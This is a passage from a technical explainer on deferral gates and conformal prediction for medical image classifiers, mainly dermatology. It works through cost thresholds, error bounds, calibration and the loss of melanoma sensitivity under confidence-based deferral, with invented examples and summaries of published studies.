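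The band changes considerably with the assumed costs. If a missed melanoma cost 50, the lower end would drop to 0.6%. If a review cost only 0.1, the band would stretch from 0.5% to 90%. Without reviews, the clinic should excise when the probability of melanoma is above 1/21, or 4.8%, and send the patient home when it is below. At that threshold both actions have an expected cost of about 0.95, so a review that cost more than 0.95 would never be worthwhile.

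A flat review cost also assumes that the clinician is equally reliable on every lesion. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied chains of classifiers in which one model passes some cases to another that uses more compute. The best rule is to defer when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of deferring. The first model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if the second model has the same error rate on every case.

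Suppose the reviewing clinician misses one melanoma in ten and makes no other mistakes. A review then costs 0.3 + 2p on average, and the deferral band shrinks to between 1.7% and 23%. At a melanoma probability of 50%, immediate excision costs 0.5 on average and a review costs 1.3, because the reviewer may miss a melanoma. The reviewer's mistakes lower the upper end of the band far more than they raise the lower end.

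In *Robust Selective Classification of Skin Lesions with Asymmetric Costs*, Carse, Suveges and colleagues (2021) tested a rule of this kind on the ISIC 2019 training images. They grouped melanomas and basal cell carcinomas as malignant and naevi as benign, trained on 12,432 images and tested on 4,972. Another 4,360 images showed diagnoses that the network had not been trained on. They weighted a missed malignant lesion 1, 10 or 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and considered 10 reasonable based on discussions with dermatologists.

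Carse and colleagues started with SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that learns during training which images to accept. They trained it in the usual way, then ignored the extra output and deferred the images with the highest expected cost. When all errors had the same cost, this performed about as well as using the extra output. When the costs differed, it lowered the average cost of accepted cases by about 0.1 at all acceptance rates below about 80%. If a missed cancer costs 10, that reduction is equivalent to one fewer missed cancer per 100 accepted lesions. The average leaves out the cost of reviews, so the result shows that expected cost ranks the cases better but doesn't show where to set the threshold.

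SelectiveNet also takes a target acceptance rate during training. On the familiar diagnoses, Carse and colleagues found that the network trained to accept everything had the lowest costs at acceptance rates down to 20%, although they had expected a lower target to help when the gate would defer many cases. A clinic may therefore be able to change its threshold later without retraining the network.

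Chow's rule compares probabilities with costs, so it needs calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking. If 3% of the lesions that the classifier rates at 1% turn out to be melanomas, the rule sends those patients home when it should defer them. Carse and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised costs at high acceptance rates and lowered them at low ones. In *Calibrating Where It Matters*, McKenna and Carse (2024) argue that calibration should focus on the probabilities at which a small change could alter the decision, and they modify temperature scaling to do this.

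In the invented example, those probabilities are about 1.5% and 70%. The lower one is hard to check. If a clinic followed up 1,000 lesions that its classifier had rated at 1.5% and found 15 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.8% to 2.5%.

### A fixed number of reviews

Costs are also hard to agree on. Seven diagnoses require 42 costs, one for each way of mistaking one diagnosis for another, and Franc and colleagues point out that the costs of a mistake and a review may not be in the same unit. A clinic that knows how many cases its staff can read can limit the deferral rate instead. *MOBA* (2019), a study of two-class problems with unequal costs, notes that such a limit requires only the costs of mistakes, not of reviews. If the clinic treats all mistakes as equal, it doesn't need to set any costs.

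To defer the least certain 20% of cases, the clinic runs the classifier on a few hundred recent images, which don't need confirmed diagnoses. It sorts the images by confidence score and sets the threshold at the score that a fifth of them fall below. It then defers every new lesion that scores below the threshold.

The number of deferred cases will still vary from day to day. If 50 lesions arrive each day and each has a 20% chance of deferral, the average is 10, but the gate defers more than 10 on about two days in five. A clinic with 15 review slots would have too few on about 3% of days. The clinic could instead wait until the end of the day and defer the 10 lesions with the lowest scores. This keeps the workload constant, but patients whose lesions aren't deferred also have to wait, and whether a lesion gets a review depends partly on which other lesions came in that day.

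A threshold based on a sample also has sampling error. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give a method for choosing a threshold that also puts a lower bound on the long-run acceptance rate, again without diagnoses. For a single threshold that defers 200 of 1,000 images, a binomial calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 22% on the true deferral rate, and a clinic should use that figure to plan its staffing.

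The error rate can still change when the workload is fixed. In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions, the gate caught 44 of the classifier's 60 errors, or 73%, and the selective risk was 2%. Suppose the next 1,000 lesions are harder and the classifier makes 120 errors. If the gate again catches 73% of them, it misses 32 and the selective risk doubles to 4%. The deferral rate is still 20%, so the workload figures don't show the change. In an easy month, the same gate would still send clinicians 200 lesions, even though those lesions would hardly need their review.

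The clinic can check whether its review capacity is sensible by looking at the lesions just below the threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every limit on the deferral rate corresponds to some cost per deferral. If the last lesion the gate defers has an expected cost of 0.05 and a review costs 0.3, the clinic is paying for reviews it does not need. If the lesion's expected cost is 0.8, more review slots would be worth the money.

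### A limit on the error rate

A clinic may prefer to fix the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted cases, and let the number of deferred cases vary. It could take some labelled cases and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 2% of accepted answers are wrong. The error rate will often be higher on new patients, because the chosen threshold met the 2% limit partly by chance. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) replace the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true error rate.

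1. Sort m labelled cases, none of them used in training, by confidence score.
2. Put the threshold at the middle case and accept every case at or above it.
3. Count the errors among the accepted cases and calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk.
4. If the bound is below the limit, move to a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise move to a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for log₂ m steps (rounded up).

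The bound comes from the binomial distribution. For k errors among n accepted cases, it is the value b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} (n choose j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. With 5 errors in 500 accepted cases and δ = 0.05, b is about 2.1%. The observed error rate is 1%, but a gate with a true rate of 2.1% would produce 5 or fewer errors about one time in twenty.

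This calculation is valid for one threshold, chosen before anyone looks at the labels. If a clinic calculates ten such bounds, each with a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%. The search also tends to select thresholds that happened to have few errors, and their bounds are the most likely to be too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ by the number of steps in the search, which halves the range of thresholds at each step. If the 500 accepted cases came from 625 labelled ones, the search takes 10 steps and each bound uses δ = 0.005, which raises the bound from 2.1% to 2.8%. A clinic with a limit of 2.5% would then have to choose a stricter threshold. Trying all 625 thresholds and dividing δ by 625 would raise the bound to 3.9%.

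However, the argument has a gap because the proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, while in a halving search the labels determine the next threshold. A clinic with enough labelled cases can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on one group of cases and calculating a single uncorrected bound on another.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures in ten classes. They set the threshold on about 5,000 images, with δ = 0.001, and tested it on about 5,000 others. With an error limit of 2%, the gate accepted 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. With a limit of 1%, it accepted 78.6% and got 0.9% wrong. The test error stayed below the calculated bound for all six limits they tried.

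Dermatology datasets rarely have 5,000 spare labelled images. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, applied a related method to HAM10000 with 500 calibration images. They found that deferring more cases stopped helping after a certain point, because too few labelled cases remained above the threshold to support a tight bound. Even with no errors, a clinic needs at least 149 accepted cases to show at 95% confidence that the selective risk is below 2%.

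Like the selective risk, the bound counts all errors equally, so it would still be 2.1% if all five errors were missed melanomas. Class-specific thresholds address this, but they require enough labelled cases in every class. The bound also holds only for new cases from the same population as the labelled ones.

When the threshold is set to meet a limit on selective risk, the deferral rate varies. A clinic that can review 20% of its cases and wants a selective risk below 2% may find that no threshold achieves both. It then has to add reviewers, use a better classifier or accept a higher risk limit.

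### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction starts from a trained classifier and n labelled calibration cases that played no part in the training. It also needs a nonconformity score V(x, y), which is larger the worse a diagnosis y fits an image x. The clinic chooses α, the share of prediction sets that may omit the true diagnosis, and computes the score of the true diagnosis for every calibration case. It sorts these scores and takes the k-th smallest as the cut-off q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The prediction set for a new image contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off:

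C(x) = {y : V(x, y) ≤ q}.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could swap places with any calibration case without changing their joint distribution. Under this assumption, the score of the new case's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any rank, from lowest to highest, among the n + 1 scores. Its chance of ranking k-th or lower is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the lists will be longer. If there are too few calibration cases, k is larger than n and the method has to return the full set every time. At α = 0.1, this happens with fewer than nine cases.

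A popular choice is the score used in adaptive prediction sets (APS), which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2020. In its simplest form, the APS score of diagnosis y is the probability the classifier gives y plus the probabilities of all the diagnoses it ranks above y. If the classifier gives an image of a melanoma a 55% probability of naevus and 33% of melanoma, the score of the true diagnosis is 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88.

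Suppose nine calibration cases have scores of 0.42, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.99, and the clinic wants 80% coverage. Then k is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and the cut-off is the eighth smallest score, 0.93. The table applies this cut-off to four new lesions.

| Lesion | Probabilities, highest first | Running totals | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Melanoma 0.90, naevus 0.07, ... | 0.90, 0.97, ... | Melanoma |
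| 2 | Naevus 0.70, melanoma 0.20, benign keratosis 0.06, ... | 0.70, 0.90, 0.96, ... | Naevus, melanoma |
| 3 | Melanoma 0.30, naevus 0.25, basal cell carcinoma 0.15, benign keratosis 0.12, actinic keratosis 0.10, ... | 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.82, 0.92, ... | The first five |
| 4 | Naevus 0.97, melanoma 0.02, ... | 0.97, 0.99, ... | Empty |

The classifier is most certain about lesion 4, but the simple score gives it an empty set because the first running total is already above the cut-off. Including the most probable diagnosis in every set prevents this and can only raise coverage. Another option is to add only a random fraction of diagnosis y's probability to the total, for both calibration and new cases. This makes empty sets less common on images the classifier is confident about, but the same image can then get different sets on different runs. A clinic that defers every case with an empty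 set should know which version it has, because the simple one may send some of its clearest lesions for review.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, so a particular clinic's coverage can fall below the target. With 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, it will usually lie between about 87% and 93%. The binomial bound, by contrast, is meant to hold for 95% of the calibration samples a clinic might draw.

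### Turning a list into an action

When the classifier returns a set with one diagnosis, the usual action for that diagnosis can follow. A small set is useful if every diagnosis in it calls for the same next step. A set of melanoma and basal cell carcinoma rules out sending the patient home, although the two cancers differ in urgency. A set of naevus and melanoma doesn't settle whether the patient can go home, so the case should go to a clinician. The same applies when the set contains every possible diagnosis.

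Mehrtens and colleagues show that systems with the same coverage can differ in how often they give a single answer and how often that answer is correct. With two classes, a system can reach 90% coverage by giving a single correct answer for 80% of cases, a single wrong one for 10%, and both classes for the rest. It can also reach 90% by listing both classes for 90% of cases and giving a single answer, always wrong, for the other 10%. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven HAM10000 diagnoses into benign and malignant, most prediction sets contained diagnoses of both kinds and were therefore uninformative.

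Coverage can also differ between small and large prediction sets. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 prediction sets with 90% coverage, and 600 of them contain a single diagnosis. If 80 of those 600 are wrong and 20 of the other 400 omit the true diagnosis, the single diagnoses are right 86.7% of the time. On HAM10000, the single-diagnosis sets exceeded the coverage target, but Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's own confidence and warn that the conformal method does not guarantee it.

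Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a case from drug discovery in which prediction sets were supposed to miss the true label 1% of the time. Among the sets that listed only "active", the ones a chemist would follow up, more than 30% were wrong. Jin and Ren see the same danger in diagnosis when clinicians check only cases whose sets list many possible diagnoses, since cases with short lists then go unchecked.

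### Calibration after a gate

A gate in front of a conformal method creates the same selection problem. Suppose a clinic computes its cut-off from 1,000 calibration cases, and 100 of the resulting sets omit the true diagnosis, so overall coverage is 90%. The gate accepts 800 of these cases. If 30 of the 100 misses are among them, accepted coverage is about 96% and the sets are longer than they need to be. If the misses are mostly confident errors and 90 of them are accepted, accepted coverage is about 89%. In tests on drug discovery and health risks, Jin and Ren found that the coverage of ordinary conformal sets could be above or below the target among selected cases.

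The remedy is to run the calibration cases through the gate, discard those it defers, and compute the cut-off from the rest. In the example, the cut-off for 90% coverage becomes the 721st smallest of 800 scores instead of the 901st smallest of 1,000. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the proof. If the gate treats the calibration cases and the new case alike, the accepted cases are still exchangeable, so the usual ranking argument applies to them. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) built a two-stage system on this principle that reached its target levels on two benchmark datasets.

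Jin and Ren show that the same filter works for both kinds of capacity gate. If the threshold is a quantile of the calibration scores, the clinic keeps the calibration cases above that quantile. If the gate defers the lowest scores in each day's batch, the threshold changes daily, so the clinic has to reselect the calibration cases and recompute the cut-off each time.

Simple filtering is not enough if the clinic used the calibration cases' diagnoses to choose the gate's threshold, as it would to limit the error rate. Swapping a calibration case with the new one could then change the threshold. Jin and Ren's general method tests this swap for each calibration case, and keeps the case only if the gate would still accept it in the new patient's position. It is simpler to set the threshold on one group of labelled cases and compute the conformal cut-off on another, although this leaves fewer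 cases for each.

Even after this correction, the guarantee covers the accepted cases as a group, so it may not hold for the subset with single-diagnosis sets. A clinic that acts only on that subset could recalibrate again for those cases, but the new sets might then contain more than one diagnosis. A more direct check is to count the wrong answers among single-diagnosis sets on fresh labelled cases and apply the binomial bound to that count.

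## Protecting the rarest classes

A gate can meet its limit on errors overall and still do badly on melanomas. In the earlier example, the gate accepts 800 of 1,000 lesions, and the classifier is right on 98% of them. Suppose 960 of the lesions are benign and 40 are melanomas, with these results:

| | Benign | Melanoma | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Right without a gate | 912 (95%) | 28 (70%) | 940 (94%) |
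| Deferred, classifier right | 136 | 20 | 156 |
| Deferred, classifier wrong | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Accepted, classifier right | 776 | 8 | 784 |
| Accepted, classifier wrong | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Right among accepted cases | 99% | 50% | 98% |

Accuracy rises from 94% among all cases to 98% among accepted ones, but melanoma sensitivity, the share of melanomas the classifier recognises, falls from 70% to 50%. The gate defers 40 of the 48 errors on benign lesions but only 4 of the 12 missed melanomas. Deferring 200 cases at random would have left about 10 missed melanomas among the accepted cases, instead of 8. The gate also defers 60% of the melanomas, compared with 18% of the benign lesions, and the classifier had recognised most of the deferred melanomas.

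The drop in sensitivity doesn't mean that the gate harms patients. The classifier alone misses 12 melanomas. With the gate, 8 of those misses are still accepted and 24 melanomas are deferred, so the result for patients also depends on how many of the 24 the clinicians recognise. But an accepted answer of "benign" is only slightly safer than before. If every error confuses benign with malignant, 1.3% of the classifier's "benign" answers are melanomas without the gate (12 of 924), compared with 1.0% with it (8 of 784).

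The numbers are invented, but a starting gap this large is realistic. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) report 85.8% accuracy over seven classes of ISIC images but 66.0% for melanoma. They had 5,849 melanoma images and gave rarer classes extra weight in training, so scarcity alone does not explain the gap.

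### Why the confident errors fall on rare classes

A classifier often assigns low confidence to the rare-class lesions it identifies correctly and high confidence to those it gets wrong. This is partly because its probabilities reflect how common each class is in the training data. HAM10000 has six naevi for every melanoma. If these were the only two diagnoses, a network trained on it would learn odds of naevus equal to six times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the image is of naevi than of melanomas.

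When naevi are six times as common as melanomas, an image needs to be only 1.5 times as typical of naevi as of melanomas to be classified as a naevus with 90% probability, but 54 times as typical of melanomas to reach 90% for melanoma. A melanoma that looks 1.5 times as typical of naevi therefore gets a confident wrong answer. One that looks ten times as typical of melanomas is classified correctly, but with a probability of only 62.5%, so a gate with a 90% threshold defers it.

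A classifier's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even if nearly all its errors fall on one diagnosis. Of the lesions it calls naevi with 90% confidence, 90% may be naevi, while the other 10% include the melanomas.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, analyse the problem through the margin, which is the confidence score with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. For two classes they define confidence as

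½ ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of the chosen class. A gate with threshold τ accepts right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or below. It defers everything in between. Raising τ therefore removes cases from both sides of zero, and a group's accuracy improves only if its wrong answers disappear faster than its right ones.

Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 1 (a probability of 88%). A group with 95% accuracy before deferral then reaches 99.5% among accepted cases, and a group that starts at 70% reaches 83%. A group that starts at 30% drops to 17%, because most of its margins are below zero. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide family of symmetric distributions, stricter thresholds always raise accuracy if it starts above 50% and always lower it if it starts below.

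By this result, sensitivity for the 40 melanomas in the example should have risen, since the classifier recognises 70% of them. It falls because 20 of the 28 correct predictions have margins close to zero, while 8 of the 12 wrong ones have margins far from zero. The worst group's margins were skewed in this direction on two of the five datasets that Jones and colleagues tested. Its accuracy started above 50%, rose as the gate deferred more cases and then fell. Jones and colleagues had no theorem for this pattern. But Khan and Ahmad's skin-lesion gate lowered the miss rate among accepted cases for all three cancers, so deferral does not always reduce sensitivity.

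A group can also improve and still fall further behind other groups. As a fair comparison, Jones and colleagues imagine a gate that accepts the same total number of right and wrong answers as the actual gate but ignores group membership. In the example, it would accept 784 of the 940 right answers and 16 of the 60 wrong ones, in the same proportions for both diagnoses. It would therefore accept about 23 recognised melanomas and 3 missed ones, giving a sensitivity of 88% instead of 50%.

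A real gate rarely does as well as this reference. Jones and colleagues show that a gate can match it at every threshold only if borderline cases are more common in the worst group than in the others, by at least the ratio of their error rates. The classifier is wrong on 30% of melanomas and 5% of benign lesions, so borderline cases would have to be at least six times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions.

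### Chest X-rays and intensive care

One of the five datasets consists of chest X-rays for detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. Jones and colleagues selected training images so that the presence of a support device matched the presence of an effusion in 90% of them. The smallest group, effusions without a device, had 5,467 of the 112,100 training images. This group matters most in practice because these patients may not have been treated yet.

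As the gate deferred more X-rays, average accuracy rose. Accuracy on effusions without a device sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell, and stayed well below the fair reference at every threshold. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the ordinary softmax score. In a test on sentence pairs, deferral helped every group, but not equally. Deferring half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

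The X-ray result comes from a dataset built to have a strong misleading cue, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary data, but skin images contain similar cues. If a network has learned to associate measurement markers with harmless lesions, as Koole and colleagues suspected, melanomas photographed beside a marker have the same problem as effusions without a tube.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predicted which of 25 conditions intensive-care patients had, using chest X-rays, hospital records or both. A gate deferred the predictions with the highest entropy. For MedFuse, the best of the standard models, AUROC (the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher predicted probability than one without it) averaged 0.739 without deferral and 0.705 across the range of deferral thresholds.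 AUROC also fell for the other four models.

Lechuga López and colleagues blame miscalibration that varies by class. MedFuse's calibration error was 2.08 percentage points overall, but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition. Conditions with a larger error among these patients also did worse under deferral. However, this error is calculated by grouping patients by their true condition, which ordinary calibration does not do. If 6% of patients had a condition and a model gave everyone a 6% probability, its overall calibration error would be zero, but the error would be 94 points among patients with the condition and 6 among the rest. MedFuse came close to this pattern for one respiratory condition, with errors of 0.68 points overall, 92 among patients with the condition and 5.5 among the rest. The large errors may therefore show mainly that the models are poor at identifying rare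 conditions, not that their probabilities are seriously wrong.

With a model of this kind, an entropy gate defers the highest-risk patients first if no patient's predicted probability exceeds 50%, because entropy then rises with the probability of the condition. The accepted patients all have low probabilities and few of them are ill, so they are harder to rank and AUROC among them falls. Sending the high-risk patients to a clinician may still be good care.

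The results of the attempted remedies fit this explanation. Temperature scaling left the average AUROC under deferral at 0.705, as expected when it preserves the order of the cases. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, but overall calibration error rose from 2.08 to 4.88 points. Lechuga López and colleagues report that the gains varied a lot between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. These results all come from one retrospective dataset.

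### Changing the training or the rule

If unequal accuracy before deferral causes much of the problem, one option is to reduce that inequality during training. Jones and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Accuracy before deferral became much more similar across groups, and deferral then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, at nearly the rate of the fair reference. The method requires a group label for each training image. These labels are easy to get when the groups are diagnoses, but harder when the groups depend on something nobody recorded, such as a marker in the picture.

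Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, change the deferral rule instead. Their objective is the balanced error, which takes the error rate among accepted cases for each group of classes and averages over the groups, plus a cost c for each deferral. They prove that a confidence threshold, which is Chow's rule for equal costs, is not the best gate for this objective. The best one first divides each diagnosis's probability by a weight α, which is the share of all cases that the gate accepts from that diagnosis's group, multiplied by the number of groups. It answers with the diagnosis that has the highest result, and it defers when

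max_y p_y(x)/α_y < Σ_y (1/α_y − μ_y) p_y(x) − c.

The terms μ_y are adjustments for each group. If they are zero, the rule defers a case when the weighted probabilities of the diagnoses it did not choose add up to more than c.

The gate in the example accepts 16 melanomas and 784 benign lesions, so the weights are 2 × 0.016 = 0.032 and 2 × 0.784 = 1.568. A lesion with a 3% probability of melanoma scores 0.94 for melanoma and 0.62 for benign. With the adjustments at zero, the rule defers this lesion if c is below 0.62 and otherwise classifies it as melanoma, whereas an ordinary confidence gate would accept it as benign.

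Because the weights and the gate depend on each other, Narasimhan and colleagues start with a guess for the weights, build the gate, count the cases it accepts in each group, update the weights and repeat. They do this for several values of μ and keep the gate with the lowest balanced error on validation images, without retraining the classifier.

The method was tested on three collections of everyday and nature photographs in which some classes had 20 or fewer training images. The table shows the balanced error averaged over deferral rates, with the classes split into two groups, rare and all others.

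| Gate | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.509 | 0.409 | 0.131 |
| Confidence threshold after balanced training | 0.359 | 0.213 | 0.111 |
| Reweighted rule, ordinary training | 0.292 | 0.205 | 0.108 |

Balanced training achieves most of the improvement even with a plain confidence threshold, so the new rule is most useful when a clinic cannot retrain its classifier. The new rule also raises the ordinary error rate, which was lowest with the plain threshold. Averaging the rare classes together can hide poor performance on one of them. A dermatology clinic might do better to use malignant and benign lesions as the two groups, although these experiments did not test that.

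A clinic can also set a separate error limit for each class. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) studies two-class gates that defer as few cases as possible while keeping the error in each class below its limit. The error rate is the share of all cases in a class, including deferred ones, that the classifier gets wrong, so the example's gate has a melanoma error of 8 in 40, or 20%. A limit on this rate is close to what a patient with a melanoma cares about, but a gate that deferred every melanoma would also meet it, so the limit is informative only alongside the deferral rate for that class.

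Rabanser and Papernot see another reason to report deferral rates by group. They warn that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for deferring people it would rather not serve.

### A threshold for each diagnosis

The gate can set its threshold by the predicted diagnosis, such as 98% confidence for "benign" and 70% for "melanoma", but not by the true diagnosis, which isn't known yet. In the example, the classifier predicted "benign" for all eight missed melanomas that pass the gate, so changing the threshold for "melanoma" would not affect them. To defer any of them, the clinic would have to raise the threshold for "benign", which would also defer some of the 776 benign lesions that the classifier got right.

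Mondrian conformal prediction gets round the problem by testing every diagnosis in turn. The clinic sorts its calibration cases by true diagnosis and computes a separate cut-off q_y for each, using only the cases with that diagnosis. The prediction set for a new image is then

C(x) = {y : V(x, y) ≤ q_y}.

The method compares the image's melanoma score with the scores of known melanomas, its naevus score with those of known naevi, and so on for each diagnosis. If new cases of a diagnosis are exchangeable with its calibration cases, the prediction sets for those new cases include the correct diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α.

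Suppose the nonconformity score is one minus the probability, and the cut-offs are 0.40 for naevus and 0.95 for melanoma. Naevus enters the set when its probability is at least 60%, and melanoma when its probability is at least 5%. A lesion with 90% for naevus and 8% for melanoma gets both labels, and a gate that defers mixed sets sends it to a clinician. A single cut-off of 0.50 for both classes would have returned only naevus.

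Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, show that a single cut-off can give uneven coverage across classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, prediction sets with a 90% target contained the true class 89.8% of the time overall, but 99.2% of the time for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. They also measured the drawbacks of separate cut-offs. In the table, the gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points.

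| Calibration images per class | One cut-off: gap, set size | Separate cut-offs: gap, set size | Clustered: gap, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354.4 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3, 1.9 | 3.4, 5.1 | 3.1, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |

With ten images per class, separate cut-offs produce much larger sets and a larger coverage gap than a single cut-off. A class with too few calibration images gets an infinite cut-off, so it appears in every set. This also widens the gap, which includes coverage above the target as well as below it.

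By the formula for prediction sets, an infinite cut-off adds only the class that lacks data to each set, although *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes it as adding every diagnosis. Adding that one class can still disable a gate that defers sets mixing benign and malignant diagnoses. If the class is squamous cell carcinoma, every set contains a cancer, so the gate can never accept a benign answer. If it is dermatofibroma, a set of naevus and dermatofibroma may still be usable, since both are harmless.

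### Borrowing strength from other classes

The last column of the table comes from a compromise by Ding and colleagues, who describe each class by the quantiles of its calibration scores, group classes with similar quantiles, and compute one cut-off per group. They use some calibration images to form the groups and the rest to compute the cut-offs. The coverage guarantee applies to each group as a whole, so coverage for a single class can fall short by as much as the largest difference between the score distributions in its group.

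In Ding and colleagues' method, classes with too few images to group share a cut-off computed from all calibration images, so the rarest classes get the same single cut-off that failed to protect them. The method also suits hundreds of classes better than seven. By the paper's rule of thumb, seven diagnoses, the smallest with 23 images, would form less than one group.

A clinic could group diagnoses by hand instead, but medically similar diagnoses may have different scores. Suppose it pools 25 dermatofibromas with 225 benign keratoses and wants 95% coverage. Of the 250 calibration scores, 11 are above the cut-off. If all 11 belong to dermatofibromas, the sets contain the true diagnosis for only 14 of the 25, or 56%.

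Scores can also be adjusted for class frequency. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) divide each diagnosis's probability by its share of the training data and include in the prediction set every diagnosis whose ratio passes a single cut-off. On a logarithmic scale, this subtracts a penalty that grows with the diagnosis's frequency. They prove that, if the probabilities are exact, this method gives the smallest sets for a given average of the class coverages.

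In HAM10000, naevi make up 66.9% of images and dermatofibromas 1.1%. If a diagnosis enters the set when its predicted probability divided by its share of images is at least 1.2, a naevus needs a probability of 80% and a dermatofibroma only 1.4%. On photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a 90% coverage target, the ordinary method returned 1.57 species on average, but coverage was below 50% for 421 of the 1,081. A separate cut-off for each species left none below 50%, but returned 780 species on average. The frequency adjustment returned 2.57 on average and left 180 species below 50%.

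Ding, Fermanian and Salmon also tried a weighted average of each class's own cut-off and the common one. Giving the class's own cut-off 99% of the weight shortened the average list from 780 species to 7.6. The guaranteed overall coverage drops from 90% to 80%, although the measured coverage stayed close to 90% in their tests. Neither method guarantees coverage for a particular class.

In HAM10000, the two smallest classes, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions, are harmless, while melanoma is the second largest of the seven. An adjustment for frequency alone would therefore favour dermatofibromas over melanomas. Adding weights to the adjustment lets the user favour chosen classes. When Ding, Fermanian and Salmon gave more weight to 33 at-risk plant species, coverage of those species improved, the lists grew slightly and the other species showed no visible loss. A clinic could give melanoma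 extra weight in the same way. Akhtar and Tanveer's system, CALCoDe, uses a class guard to protect weakly covered diagnoses.

### How many cases a rare class needs

Setting a separate cut-off for a diagnosis at 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration cases of that diagnosis. With 18, the conformal cut-off would be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the cut-off is infinite. With 19 to 38 cases, the cut-off is always the highest score, so a single unusual image can determine it.

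With 19 calibration cases, true coverage varies from one calibration sample to the next and can fall below 95%. If the scores have no ties, it follows a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 1. The mean is 95%, but the chance that coverage is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

A gate makes the shortage worse because only accepted calibration cases count towards the cut-off. If the 1,000 lesions in the example were the calibration set, the 40 melanomas would be enough for a finite 95% cut-off without the gate. The gate accepts only 16 of them, so the cut-off for melanoma would be infinite.

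Checking the result requires additional cases that were not used for training or calibration. If the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for all n of these cases, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, has a lower limit of n/(n + 1.96²). For 20 cases the limit is 84%, so even after a perfect test result, the sets could still miss the true diagnosis in about one case in six.

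To show at 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%, a clinic needs 59 cases without a failure. If true coverage were 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, while the chance of 58 in a row would be slightly over 5%. If there is one failure, the clinic needs 93 cases in total. Even a system with 97% true coverage would get all 59 right only about one time in six, so a realistic test needs more than 59 cases.

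HAM10000 has 115 dermatofibroma images. A 60/20/20 split gives 69 for training, 23 for calibration and 23 for testing. The 23 calibration images are enough to set a cut-off, at their highest score. But if the gate defers 30% of them, only 16 remain and the cut-off becomes infinite. A perfect result on the 23 test images has a Wilson lower limit of 86%. Holding back 59 images for testing and 19 for calibration would leave 37 for training, which would probably make the classifier worse at recognising dermatofibromas.

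All these calculations treat the images as independent, but HAM10000 contains several images of some lesions. If 20 test images show 10 lesions twice each, and the system always gives both images of a lesion the same result, the evidence amounts to 10 out of 10 rather than 20 out of 20, and the Wilson lower limit drops from 84% to 72%. The test is also too easy if images of the same lesion appear in both the training and test sets.

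Jones and colleagues dealt with both problems in their chest X-ray data by keeping all of a patient's images in the same part of the data and counting one prediction per examination. A skin clinic can likewise split its images by patient and count one result per lesion.

Cross-validation makes more use of scarce images. The clinic divides the patients into five groups and tests on each group in turn, using a system trained and calibrated on the other four, so every dermatofibroma is tested once. If the 115 images showed 115 different lesions, they would be enough to demonstrate 95% coverage even with one failure. But the result comes from five slightly different systems, none of which is exactly the one the clinic will use.

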